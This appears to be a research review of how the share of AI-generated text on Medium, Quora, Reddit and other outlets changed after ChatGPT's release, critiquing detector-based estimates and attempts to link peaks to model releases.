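Moderation could instead explain the later part of the fall. *How Quora uses Pangram to handle AI-written answers* (Spero, 2024) reports that Quora began working with Pangram, a detector company, in April 2024 and had identified more than a million AI-generated posts by September. Spero doesn't compare Quora with other sites and has a product to sell, but the dates match the renewed decline in Quora's AI share from June 2024. If Quora removed those posts before Sun and colleagues collected their sample, the measured share would fall even if members used chatbots as much as ever. The work with Pangram cannot explain the first part of the fall, because the share had already dropped from 39 percent to 31 percent or less by the start of 2024.

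Other changes at Quora had the opposite effect. Nieman Lab (2024) excerpts a TechCrunch report from May 2024 that Quora itself was showing answers written by Poe on some questions. If those answers are in the sample, they raise the share without any member having used a chatbot. A Slate article covered in Slashdot's *Is AI Hastening the Demise of Quora?* describes prominent human writers deleting their work and leaving, which also raises the machine-written share of what remains. Members' own use of chatbots may therefore have fallen more steeply than the curve.

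AI use on Quora may have been much lower than Sun and colleagues estimated. In *10.9% of Quora Answers are AI-Generated in 2024*, Lambert ran Originality.ai's detector on several thousand answers and found that 6.93 percent were likely AI-generated in 2022, 11.86 percent in 2023 and 10.94 percent in 2024. The drop from 2023 to 2024 was less than one percentage point. Yearly averages would flatten a peak in August, but they cannot explain why Lambert's figures are so much lower overall.

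Lambert's figure of 6.93 percent for 2022 is also hard to accept as a measure of chatbot use. The same detector found 3.06 percent in 2020. If the rate stayed at that level through November 2022 and the answers were spread evenly over the year, about half of December's answers would have had to be machine-written to produce the 2022 figure. That is three times the share Sun and colleagues found for that month. A change in the mix of answers is a more likely explanation, since Lambert collected them by searching for themes such as "cars" and "technology". Sun and colleagues therefore have the better evidence that Quora's share fell substantially, though nobody has good evidence of why it fell.

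Medium's rules had no comparable effect on its share of AI-generated writing. Under guidelines quoted by The Decoder, writers had to label AI-assisted stories, and Medium would not distribute fully AI-generated ones beyond the writer's own network. Cyber Daily reported that, from 1 May 2024, Medium also barred writers from earning money on AI-generated stories through its paywall. The measured share was highest five months later. These rules limit an article's audience and income but leave it online, where Sun and colleagues could still count it. Few writers followed the labelling rule. Sun and colleagues searched for keywords and typical phrases and found disclosures from only 0.81 percent of authors.

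### Which topics and authors on Medium

Sun and colleagues could study topics and authors only on Medium. The share of AI-generated text rose quickly in all nine topics they tracked after ChatGPT came out. From December 2022 to October 2024, "Technology" had the highest share and "Software Development" the second highest. They suggest that technical people knew about chatbots sooner and used them more, that technical articles have a regular structure that models imitate well, and that readers of these articles care more about accuracy than about a personal story. The share began to rise in all nine topics together, so the monthly data show that technical topics reached higher levels, but not that technical writers started earlier.

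Sun and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 authors with at least ten articles, at least one of them flagged, and ran the detector on everything they had published. It classified an average of 54.0 percent of articles as machine-written among authors with 1,000 followers or fewer, and lower shares among those with more. Sun and colleagues suppose that less experienced writers use chatbots to keep up their output, while well-known ones protect a recognisable style.

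The 54 percent figure does not describe small authors in general, because the sample included only authors with at least one flagged article. People who had written a lot were also more likely to be included. At a false-positive rate of 1.82 percent, someone with ten human-written articles has a 17 percent chance of at least one false flag, and someone with a hundred has an 84 percent chance, if the errors are independent. Prolific writers who never used a chatbot are therefore likely to be in the sample, and if they also have more followers, they lower the average for the larger accounts. Account age matters too, because an account opened in 2023 to publish chatbot articles has had little time to gain readers.

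Readers responded less to the flagged articles. In a balanced sample of 16,600, articles that OSM-Det classed as human received an average of 128 "claps" (Medium's likes) and 7.4 comments, against 69 claps and 4.2 comments for those it classed as machine-written. The gap held among authors with similar follower numbers, so it does not come only from small authors using chatbots more. The share of flagged articles rose despite the weaker response, perhaps because people who publish often value the effort a chatbot saves more than the claps they lose.

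Sun and colleagues also dated the first flagged article by each of the 1,000 authors. The number of authors with a first flagged article rose sharply in the month of ChatGPT's release and was fairly steady in the months after. If all of these authors had stayed and kept writing at the same rate, Medium's share should have kept rising at a regular pace. Its growth slowed after July 2023, which suggests that some early users cut back or left.

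False positives complicate this reading, because even an author who never uses a chatbot will eventually have an article wrongly flagged as machine-written. Someone who had published thirty articles before ChatGPT came out would have had a 42 percent chance of at least one false positive by then. These errors occur a few at a time each month, so they can explain part of the steady stream of first flagged articles but not the jump at the release.

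## Do the peaks on Reddit line up with later model releases?

La Cava and colleagues measured 51 subreddits separately and found that in one of them, more than 8 percent of long comments were flagged in a single month. They linked such peaks to the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 in 2023 and a group of models in 2024. The ChatGPT link agrees with the jumps on Medium and Quora. The other two links have much weaker evidence, and the dates of the peaks they found fit those releases poorly.

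### Where and when the share was highest

La Cava and colleagues collected comments and submissions from 2022 to 2024. Their sample has 18 subreddits for social support, 13 for information seeking, 10 for identity, 5 for discussion and 5 for chit-chat. The social support category is broad and includes r/SuicideWatch, r/lifehacks and r/malefashionadvice. Of the 38 million comments, 9 million had at least 250 tokens. They ran Fast-DetectGPT on those, using the strict threshold of 0.99.

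Lowering that threshold to 0.95 doubled the estimated share, so about as many comments scored between 0.95 and the stricter threshold as above it. Nobody knows how many of these extra comments were written by people, so the size of the share is uncertain. The timing of the peaks should depend less on the threshold, because the same one was used for every month.

The table gives the highest share in each type of community. The submission figures are quarterly because long submissions were too sparse for monthly ones.

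| Type of community | Highest month, comments | Highest quarter, submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | r/askscience, 6.33%, July 2023 | r/CryptoCurrency, 6.00%, July–September 2023 |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice, 7.69%, July 2023 | r/tifu, 4.16%, April–June 2024 |
| Discussion | r/politics, 1.28%, September 2023 | r/changemyview, 3.45%, July–September 2024 |
| Identity | r/teenagers, 8.46%, February 2023 | r/socialism, 7.53%, October–December 2022 |
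| Chit-chat | r/funny, 3.13%, May 2023 | r/CasualConversation, 3.30%, July–September 2024 |

These figures are peaks, and most subreddits had much lower shares in most months. r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had hardly any flagged comments, which La Cava and colleagues attribute to community norms that favour spontaneous replies. They attribute the high share in r/teenagers to curiosity, familiarity with digital tools and quick spread among friends. Both explanations are plausible guesses.

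Flagged comments resemble chatbot writing in some ways. They were longer than human comments in every type of community, averaging 335 words against 264 in information-seeking ones. This is weak evidence, because Fast-DetectGPT catches long machine-written texts more easily than short ones. Tone is better evidence, since the detector does not test for it. In all five types of community, a separate classifier found more admiration and appreciation in flagged comments than in human ones, and less writing about shared experience.

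Some of the peaks may depend on very few posts. The figure for r/malefashionadvice, 7.69 percent, could come from one flagged comment out of 13, although it could also come from 100 out of 1,300. The figure for r/socialism, 7.53 percent, could come from seven flagged submissions out of 93, and the chart of submissions includes subreddits that averaged as little as one submission a day, or about 92 a quarter. July 2023 was also unusual because many subreddits restricted posting that summer to protest Reddit's pricing changes, as Ibrahim and Zaki point out. The percentage of flagged posts varies more by chance in a subreddit with fewer posts.

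The r/socialism peak is also hard to attribute to chatbots because ChatGPT was available for only 32 of that quarter's 92 days. If chatbots wrote all the flagged submissions and members posted at an even rate, more than a fifth of the submissions after the release would have been machine-written, twice the share that Sun and colleagues measured on Medium in December 2022. A few wrongly flagged posts are a more likely cause of the peak.

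### The first rise

La Cava and colleagues connect the first measurable increase, in November 2022, with ChatGPT, but ordinary variation is a better explanation, as it is for the small November increase on Quora. ChatGPT came out on November 30, so about 30 percent of that day's long comments would have had to be machine-written to raise the monthly share by one percentage point.

The following months are much stronger evidence. The share rose across nearly all the subreddits, and flagged comments were more concentrated than at any other time in the three years. La Cava and colleagues describe a surge that lasted until September 2023, after which the share was relatively stable. All five comment peaks in the table fall within that surge, between two and ten months after ChatGPT's release. No type of community reached a new high for comments in 2024, when models were better and easier to get.

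### GPT-4 and the models of early 2024

La Cava and colleagues first write that several later peaks "may correspond to later LLM [large language model] releases". Higher shares in the first half of 2023, in communities such as r/askscience and r/teenagers, coincided with GPT-4, and a renewed increase in the first half of 2024 coincided with releases including Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama. In their discussion of the results, they drop the "may" and refer to "peaks of prevalence corresponding to major releases of new LLMs". They matched the peaks to the releases by eye, without a statistical test.

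GPT-4's release does not match the peak in either subreddit that La Cava and colleagues name. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the release on 14 March 2023, but the share in r/teenagers had already peaked in February. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot that month, but La Cava and colleagues date the model to March. The free version of ChatGPT, then in its third month, is a simpler explanation for a peak among teenagers than GPT-4, which OpenAI offered to paying subscribers.

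The share in r/askscience peaked in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release and outside the half-year that La Cava and colleagues connect with it. GPT-4 may have had a delayed effect, since people take time to adopt a new model. But unless researchers fix the length of the delay before they look at the data, they can attribute almost any later peak to a release. Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in the month of the peak, but La Cava and colleagues do not connect it with either, and releases were so frequent that a peak in most months would fall near one.

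The chosen half-year also includes about ten weeks before GPT-4's release and fifteen after. If people were still discovering ChatGPT, one would expect higher shares across the whole period even without GPT-4. The data would support an effect of GPT-4 only if the share rose faster after mid-March than before.

For early 2024, the dates of the named releases are close together:

| Date in 2024 | Event | Source |
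|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Google renames its Bard chatbot Gemini and launches a mobile app | Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini* |
| March | Anthropic announces Claude 3 | Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) |
| 17 March | xAI publishes the weights of Grok-1 | xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) |
| 18 April | Meta releases Llama 3 | Meta |

The Grok release is unlikely to have caused more machine-written comments. xAI released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Grok-1, a raw model with 314 billion parameters that it had not adapted for dialogue, so forum members could not simply open it and ask for help with a reply. The other three releases gave people new or better chatbots, but they came within ten weeks of each other, so a chart of monthly shares cannot separate their effects.

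ChatGPT also became easier to use that spring, when OpenAI dropped the sign-up requirement and opened GPT-4o to free users. La Cava and colleagues mention neither change, although many more forum members already knew ChatGPT than knew the four models they name. If the share did rise in early 2024, easier access to ChatGPT explains it at least as well as those four models do. Any rise also cannot have been large across the whole sample, because La Cava and colleagues describe the share as relatively stable after September 2023.

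The detector makes a rise from other companies' models harder to detect. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments generated by four models, and it could reliably distinguish only GPT-4o's from human ones. The detector may have done better in the study by La Cava and colleagues, because the other three models are newer than those released in early 2024 and Ibrahim and Zaki allowed shorter comments. Still, if many people had switched from ChatGPT to Claude, the measured share of AI-generated text might have fallen while the true share stayed the same.

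Three of the ten peaks in the first table (r/teenagers and r/funny for comments, and r/tifu for submissions) fall in the two half-years that La Cava and colleagues connect with new models. Those half-years cover nearly half of the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024, so three matches out of ten don't suggest a link. This check is only partial, because the table lists only the highest point for each type, and a smaller peak elsewhere in the data could match a release better.

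### Flags in r/teenagers before ChatGPT

r/teenagers has the highest peak in the study, but its flagged comments are also the hardest to interpret. The detector was already flagging some of them in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues read a number of these comments and found very poor text, with missing punctuation and repeated patterns. They think that early text-generating programs probably wrote them.

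The flags could also be false positives. Language models easily predict repeated phrases, so a person who pastes the same line thirty times produces very predictable text. The 250-token minimum makes this more likely in communities where most people write briefly, since long comments there are more often jokes or pasted blocks. In submissions to identity communities, flagged texts were far more repetitive than human ones, averaging 10.0 against 3.5 on a measure of how much a text shrinks when compressed, though scores for flagged texts varied enormously. In social support communities, both groups averaged about 3.2.

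r/teenagers also had too many early flags to dismiss as a few stray comments. La Cava and colleagues compared votes on flagged and human comments only in months when a subreddit had at least 50 of each. r/teenagers had seven such months with a significant difference, and the earliest was April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The peak of 8.46 percent in February 2023 therefore includes whatever was setting off the detector in 2022. Subtracting the subreddit's own baseline would give a better estimate of how much ChatGPT added.

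### A small group of users

La Cava and colleagues also counted the users behind the flagged comments, leaving out those with a single post. The average share of users with flagged comments peaked at about 2 percent, and the maximum reached 3 percent in some periods. Between 10 and 40 percent of these users' comments were flagged, and that share stayed at around 20 percent after the first wave. La Cava and colleagues conclude that about 2 percent of active users produced all the machine-written text.

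These numbers suggest that very active users caused the highest peaks. The share in a community is the product of three quantities:

share = (percentage of users who post machine-written text) × (fraction of their comments that are machine-written) × (their comments per person ÷ the average per person)

If 2 percent of users have a model write 20 percent of their comments, and they comment as often as everyone else, the share of model-written comments is 0.4 percent. With 3 percent of users and 40 percent of their comments, it is 1.2 percent. To reach the 8.46 percent in r/teenagers, those users would have to write about seven times as many long comments as the average member. They would not have to be quite so active if the percentage of members using a model in r/teenagers was higher than the maximum for its type of community, which it may have been.

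When so few people write so much of the text, the date of a peak may depend on the habits of individuals. In a subreddit with 500 long comments a month, one person who posts 40 from a chatbot adds 8 percentage points to the chatbot-written share. The peak ends when that person loses interest or a moderator bans the account, neither of which is related to a model release.

False positives can also make a small group of members look like chatbot users. Suppose that nobody in a community uses a chatbot, that everyone writes four long comments a month, and that the detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of comments. In a typical month, about 2 percent of members will have a flagged comment, and for nearly all of them it will be one of their four comments, or 25 percent of their output. These invented figures are close to the ones La Cava and colleagues report. The rise after ChatGPT's release is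 still evidence of adoption, because a constant error rate would give a flat line. The level that remained afterwards was only slightly higher than the early one, so it is much weaker evidence of a lasting group of users.

Votes may have encouraged some people to keep using AI. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of flagged and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. The scores differed significantly in 26, and flagged comments scored higher in 25 of those. Ten of the 26 were in r/relationship_advice, spread between December 2022 and November 2024, so that subreddit had at least 50 flagged comments in each of those ten months. Where the scores of submissions differed, flagged texts mostly did worse, as they did among articles on Medium. The comparison did not adjust for comment topic or author popularity.

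La Cava and colleagues consider their study period too short to show whether chatbot use persists. They also point out that 51 popular subreddits are a small part of Reddit, that other platforms may differ, and that their method cannot give an exact share of chatbot-written text. People may begin to write more like chatbots, which would make later months harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Image generators and art subreddits

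Programs that generate images from text became widely available before ChatGPT, so art communities provide an earlier case for comparing posts with release dates. In *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) studied 57 art subreddits from their creation to the end of 2023. They excluded r/aiArt because it is dedicated to AI images.

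The researchers relied on what Reddit users wrote about images rather than trying to detect AI images. They searched image posts and their comments for 68 keywords, such as the names of image generators, and had GPT-4o classify what each matching text implied. A post counted as labelled if the person who posted the image said or implied that AI had made it, and as suspected if another member did so in a comment. They found 5,998 labelled posts and 4,375 suspected ones, with 576 in both groups. Together, these made up 0.49 percent of image posts in 2022 and 2023.

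In a sample, GPT-4o's classifications matched the researchers' own for 93 percent of titles, 82 percent of comments by the person who posted the image and 84 percent of comments by others. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 87, 49 and 55 percent, so GPT-4o did only slightly better than that for titles but much better for comments.

| Date | Image generators | Posts in the art subreddits |
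|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | | Labelled posts begin to rise |
| April 2022 | OpenAI releases DALL-E 2 | Labelled posts still rising |
| July 2022 | Midjourney opens its beta version to the public | Labelled posts still rising |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | Labelled posts peak; suspected posts rise sharply |
| August 2022 to January 2023 | | Suspected posts at their highest |
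| To the end of 2023 | | Labelled posts decline; suspected posts stay relatively high |

The labelled posts peaked in the month of Stable Diffusion's release and one month after Midjourney's, a closer match than any on Reddit after ChatGPT. The pattern was similar in subreddits that ban AI images and in those with no rule about them. It also held when Matatov and colleagues gave every subreddit equal weight, so a few large communities did not cause it.

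Even here, the releases cannot explain the whole rise, which began in early 2022, before any of the three generators came out. One account was responsible for part of it, with 602 posts between mid-January and early May, about a tenth as many as all the study's labelled posts. The difference between labelled and suspected posts remained without that account. The three releases also came within five months of one another, so each may have contributed to the peak. Like La Cava and colleagues, Matatov and colleagues compared the dates without a statistical test.

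The decline after August 2022 is harder to interpret, because the number of labelled posts depends on both how many people use AI and how many disclose it. If members post 100 AI images every month but the share they label falls from 80 to 20 percent, labelled posts fall from 80 to 20 a month even though AI use hasn't changed. Matatov and colleagues suggest that the novelty wore off, rules changed, and people became more reluctant to disclose their use of AI.

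There is some evidence for that reluctance. In subreddits with no rule about AI, the share of comments accusing a post of using AI that were negative rose from 28 percent in early 2023 to 51 percent by the end of the year. In subreddits that ban AI images, it rose only from 39 to 42 percent. People who expect hostile replies have a good reason not to label their posts. By the time of the study, 24 of the 57 subreddits had banned AI images, so many people also risked having a labelled post removed.

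Counts of suspected posts do not measure use either, because they reflect what other members believe, and people are often wrong about whether AI made an image. Matatov and colleagues found that popular posts attract more accusations, probably because more people see them. Accusations may have stayed frequent because people continued to post AI images without saying so, or because members had learned to be suspicious of everyone. In 87 percent of suspected posts, the poster had not mentioned AI before someone else did, which fits both explanations.

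Matatov and colleagues also followed individual posters to see how many stayed. Newcomers, people posting their first image in a subreddit, made about a quarter of the labelled AI posts but less than 7 percent of all image posts. The table shows how many of the 2022 and 2023 newcomers whose first image was labelled as AI posted again at least a month later.

| Type of subreddit | Began with a labelled AI image | All newcomers who posted images |
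|---|---|---|
| No rule about AI | 17.8% | 18.7% |
| AI images banned | 8.6% | 23.5% |

In subreddits with no rule about AI, people who started with AI images were about as likely to return as anyone else. Most newcomers leave, whatever they post. If a generator attracts many first-time posters, the resulting peak will fade quickly unless more keep arriving, even if AI images appeal to their makers as much as drawings do to theirs. Newcomers who started with AI images left much more often where such images were banned, probably because of the rules or the reception. In both types of subreddit, about half of the later image posts by those who returned had an AI label.

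## Did ChatGPT's release act like a switch or start a gradual climb?

La Cava and colleagues matched peaks to releases by eye. A regression can test more precisely whether the series jumped at the release or only began to climb. Researchers have mostly tested this on texts from outside online communities, such as preprints, press releases, news articles and podcasts. These series can be compared with Medium, Quora and Reddit but can't stand in for them. Several also track a sign of chatbot writing, such as a word or punctuation mark that chatbots favour, instead of the share of text written by chatbots.

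### Jumps, slopes and delayed starts

An interrupted time series is a regression that asks whether a series changed its level or its slope at a known date. Public health researchers use it to evaluate measures such as smoking bans. The standard equation is

Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D

Y is the value in period t, for example the share in a given month. T is the release date, and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The first two terms describe the old trend, which starts at b0 and changes by b1 each month. b2 is the jump at the release relative to the old trend, and b3 is the change in slope afterwards. The estimated effect at any later date is b2 + b3·(t − T).

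The last term of the equation needs (t − T) rather than t. With t, b2 would be the gap between the old and new trend lines at the start of the series, which may be years before the release. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a tutorial on the method, originally contained a version that could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) published the form above as a correction.

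The table shows the equation's results for three invented series. Each has a share of 2 percent before the release, and the regression covers the twelve months after it.

| What the share does after the release | b2 (jump) | b3 (change of slope per month) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to 6% at once and stays there | +4 | 0 |
| Rises by half a point every month | 0 | +0.5 |
| Stays at 2% for six months, then gains a point a month | −1.3 | +0.56 |

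The third series never fell, but b2 is negative because the regression fits one straight line to all twelve months. The rise in the second half tilts that line so that it starts too low. The fitted slope is also wrong for every month, since the real slope was 0 and then 1. If a researcher allows for the delay by moving the break to the end of the flat months, the equation fits exactly, with no jump and a slope change of 1.

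Researchers can easily find an effect if they move the break after looking at the data, so Lopez Bernal and colleagues say it is essential to state the expected shape in advance, a step that researchers often skip. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) gives an example of this reasoning. The petition platform began by testing a built-in AI writing tool, so the researchers expected its staged introduction to change the slope of the series. In countries with the tool, the slopes for petitions' vocabulary diversity, reading level and length increased once testing began.

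Sun and colleagues did not fit this equation to Medium or Quora, but their monthly figures allow rough estimates. Medium's share jumped by about 8 percentage points in December 2022, then rose by nearly 3 points a month until July 2023. Quora's jumped by about 13 points, then rose by about 3 a month until August. Both sites therefore had a jump and a steeper slope, and roughly two thirds of the rise to that summer came after December. The jump itself may have been a fast climb within December, but monthly figures are too coarse to tell. Reddit's much smaller rise was closer to a switch, since it was nearly complete by February 2023.

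### A year's delay in medical preprints

Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, searched for em-dashes in the Discussion sections of 69,632 preprints on medRxiv, a server where health researchers post papers before peer review. Chatbots have a reputation for using em-dashes freely, while most keyboards have no key for them. The share of preprints with at least one em-dash in that section stayed between 4.0 and 4.6 percent in every year from 2020 to 2023. It rose to 8.0 percent in 2024 and 20.3 percent in 2025, peaking at 23.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

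Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance and fitted the equation to 24 quarters, with the break at ChatGPT's release. The slope was almost flat before the release (b1 = 0.010), the level dropped at the release (b2 = −0.80), and the slope increased sharply afterwards (b3 = +0.199 per quarter). These coefficients are on the logit scale, the natural logarithm of the odds (the proportion with an em-dash divided by the proportion without). A b3 of 0.199 means that the odds grew by about an extra 22 percent each quarter.

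Em-dash use in the preprints did not halve when ChatGPT came out, although a b2 of −0.80, taken literally, means that it fell from about 4 percent to about 2. Starting from the pre-release average, the fitted line gives about 2 percent just after the release, 4.4 percent a year later, 9.5 percent after two years and 20 percent after three. It roughly follows the later data but is too low for most of 2023, as in the third row of the invented table. The rise in the preprints started late, but the coefficients show only that there was no upward jump.

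Em-dashes seem to be more common when authors use AI. In 2025, 32.1 percent of preprints with declared AI use contained one, compared with 19.9 percent of those without a declaration. But most preprints with declared AI use had no em-dash, so the 20.3 percent is not an estimate of the machine-written share.

The length of the delay also depends on the marker. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), the share of open-access papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, that used some form of "underscore" rose from 3.6 percent in 2022 to about 20 percent in 2024. That is more than a fivefold increase by the year in which em-dashes on medRxiv had only doubled. The collections differ, and the "underscore" count covers more of each paper. However, journal papers usually appear later than preprints, so the word should not have spread so early if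 researchers had waited until 2024 to use chatbots. Some of the em-dash's delay probably comes from the em-dash itself. For example, if the chatbots of 2023 used it less than later ones, the same amount of chatbot use would have left fewer traces.

*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), which covers nearly 150,000 press releases from the US Congress, finds a still later change, with em-dash use shifting only in 2025. The proposed explanation is that models had by then become good enough for routine office work, but staff turnover or a new political climate could also have changed how offices write.

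### Complaints, job postings and speech

Liang, Zhang and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate the AI-assisted share of consumer complaints, corporate press releases, job postings and governmental press releases. The share began rising rapidly three to four months after ChatGPT's release in complaints, and after about five months in job postings. Growth levelled off from mid to late 2023. This pattern is the climb that levels off described earlier, with a late start.

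Cell Press' *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, which announced the study's publication in the journal *Patterns* in October 2025, instead predicted that AI use would keep increasing from an average of 17 percent. The two descriptions agree that every series rose over the first two years as a whole, but they differ on whether use was still rising at the end.

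The take-off date is when the rise became large enough to measure, so a lag of a few months does not mean that nobody used a chatbot in the meantime. The method gave an estimate of 1.8 percent even for complaints with no machine text, so it cannot reliably tell a very small share from zero. If 0.2 percent of complaints were AI-assisted in the first month and the share doubled every month, it would not pass 1.8 percent until the fifth month.

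Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the break date itself for speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. This test is useful because this kind of regression can find changes at almost any date. For example, *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) found lasting shifts even after the releases of early models that the public barely used.

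Yakura and colleagues transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation. They measured which words OpenAI's models add when editing human text, such as "delve" and "meticulous". For each word they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that the models neither favour nor avoid and that had followed the same course before the release. Their equation allows the slope to change at the break but does not allow a jump, so it could not have detected a switch.

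They then moved the assumed break through the data one month at a time, each time comparing the 24 months before it with the 18 months after. The table gives the average change in slope for the 36 words that the models favour most.

| Assumed break | Change of slope (log10 frequency per year) | Roughly, extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 28 earlier months whose later window ended before ChatGPT's release | +0.0004 on average | none |
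| ChatGPT's release | +0.033 | 8% |
| September 2023 (the highest) | +0.042 | 10% |

The favoured words began to spread faster around ChatGPT's release, and the strongest break in the trend came about nine months later, in September. That date is approximate because estimates for breaks one month apart use nearly all the same data. A delay is unsurprising in speech, since people have to pick up a word before they say it unprompted. A podcast guest who says "delve" may never have used a chatbot, so this series is a less direct measure of the machine-written share than the others.

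In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44 percent above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but 15 percent below it in the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and when GPT-5 edited scientific abstracts, it used the word less than human authors did. The decline in "delve" alone is therefore not evidence that people stopped using chatbots.

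### Why bloggers and answer-writers might move sooner

The best-supported explanation is that small publishers with little oversight can change their habits immediately. In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) ran a detector on 15.46 million articles published by 3,074 news sites from January 2022 to May 2023, and fitted an interrupted time series. They grouped the sites by popularity and by whether other researchers had labelled them misinformation sources.

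| News sites | Jump in the share at ChatGPT's release, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Misinformation sites, all | +0.50 |
| Misinformation sites outside the ten million most visited websites | +1.68 |
| Mainstream sites, all | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Mainstream sites among the 10,000 most visited websites | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Mainstream sites outside the ten million most visited websites | +0.79 |

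The detector and the method were the same for every group, so neither explains why the least visited sites moved first. These jumps are much smaller than those on Medium and Quora, and a few sites, including awarenessact.com, drove much of the early increase and then cut back sharply. Still, the little-known sites are more like bloggers than newspapers are, because a single person may decide how the text gets written. Sun and colleagues found more flagged writing on Medium among authors with few followers, which fits this explanation, but their finding is about how much those authors used chatbots rather than how soon they started.

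Writing time is another plausible explanation. A blog post or a Quora answer can be written and published in an afternoon, while many preprints posted in early 2023 must have been drafted before ChatGPT existed. This could explain a delay of several months in preprints, but not why em-dash use stayed flat for most of a year. Complaints and job postings take little time to write, so writing time does not explain their delays either.

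Czuma suggests that cautious professionals adopt tools slowly and that chatbots improved until researchers trusted them with their prose, but notes that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The jumps on Medium and Quora show that the first ChatGPT already wrote well enough for many people who post there, so if quality held researchers back, it was because they had higher standards for the text.

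Money and technical knowledge have weaker support as explanations for earlier adoption. Medium pays some writers, which gives them a reason to publish more, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether paid writers started using AI earlier. Technical topics on Medium reached the highest shares but did not start to rise earlier than other topics.

Differences in measurement may also explain part of the contrast. Sun and colleagues used a detector trained on chatbot text, which can respond to many features, while Czuma counted one punctuation mark. Running the same detector on preprints and blog posts from the same months would allow a fair comparison.

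### What a lag does to peaks and release dates

If a release can take months to have an effect, the month of a peak isn't enough to tell which release caused it. The releases in the list that Dai and colleagues used were 81 days apart on average. A researcher who allows for a lag of up to five months, as in job postings, will therefore find about two of them in that period before a typical peak. Allowing for up to a year, as the preprints would require, gives four or five, not counting other companies' models.

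AI use in consumer complaints took off in March 2023, three to four months after ChatGPT's release and the same month GPT-4 and Claude came out. The rise could be a delayed effect of ChatGPT or an immediate effect of a newer model. The free ChatGPT is the more likely cause, but the date alone is not enough to tell.

Matching peaks to releases is also a poor way to find which release caused a rise. When people adopt a chatbot gradually, as on Quora, the share starts to rise soon after the release but peaks much later. The start of a rise, or a bend in it, is closer in time to the release that caused it.

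Later releases may not show the same lag as ChatGPT's. In late 2022, most people had to learn that such a chatbot existed, try it and find a use for it. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 as the default for free users in May 2024, regular users of ChatGPT got a new model without doing anything. Any effect on how much they posted could have appeared within days, while any effect from people who started using ChatGPT because of the news would have appeared more slowly.

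## How can a release effect be told from coincidence?

Releases are so frequent that a peak in machine-written text can fall near one by chance, so researchers need to know how often that would happen.

### How often a peak matches a release by accident

Dai and colleagues listed twelve OpenAI releases for their study of r/ChatGPT, nine between March 2023 and December 2024 and three in 2025. A researcher could count a month as matched if OpenAI released something on the list in that month or the month before.

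| Release | Date | Months that count as matched |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT API (access for programmers) | 1 March 2023 | March, April 2023 |
| Plugins, wide release | 12 May 2023 | May, June 2023 |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | 6 July 2023 | July, August 2023 |
| Voice | 25 September 2023 | September, October 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | November, December 2023 |
| GPT Store | 10 January 2024 | January, February 2024 |
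| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | May, June 2024 |
| Advanced Voice Mode | 30 July 2024 | July, August 2024 |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | September, October 2024 |

Only March, April, November and December 2024 remain unmatched, so 18 of the 22 months count as matches. A peak in a randomly chosen month would therefore count as matching an OpenAI release 82 percent of the time. Adding Claude 3 (March 2024) and Llama 3 (April 2024) raises the count to 20 of 22. Dai and colleagues' longer timeline also includes a GPT-4o update in November 2024 and the video generator Sora in December, and adding those two matches all 22 months.

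Matches this easy to get provide almost no evidence of a release effect. Even if peaks had nothing to do with releases, five independent peaks would all match 37 percent of the time. The probability that every peak matches by chance falls below 5 percent only with at least 15 peaks.

A stricter rule counts only the month of the release. This leaves 9 matched months out of 22, so four independent matches in a row would be enough to make coincidence unlikely. But peaks in different subreddits are not independent, because the same events affect many of them. The Reddit comment peaks of May, July and September 2023 all fall in release months on this list, but four of the seven months from March to September 2023, when the first surge was still under way, were release months. The releases in those three peak months were plugins, Code Interpreter and a voice feature, which are unlikely reasons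 to post more machine-written comments.

### Placebo dates

A better test is to apply the same method to dates without a release and see what effect it estimates. Ibrahim and Zaki did this with Reddit post counts to study whether people stopped asking strangers for advice once they could ask a chatbot.

Before looking at any results, the researchers sorted communities by the kind of reply a member wants. In 26 informational subreddits, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, a fact or a procedure is enough. Another 29 are for emotional support, and six are for questions asked out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. The controls are 90 hobby subreddits, such as r/knitting, where members mostly share projects and photos that a chatbot cannot replace.

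They compared the number of posts from December 2022 to May 2023 with the number in the same six calendar months a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings. They then subtracted the change in the hobby subreddits over the same period:

effect = (change in log posts, informational) − (change in log posts, hobby)

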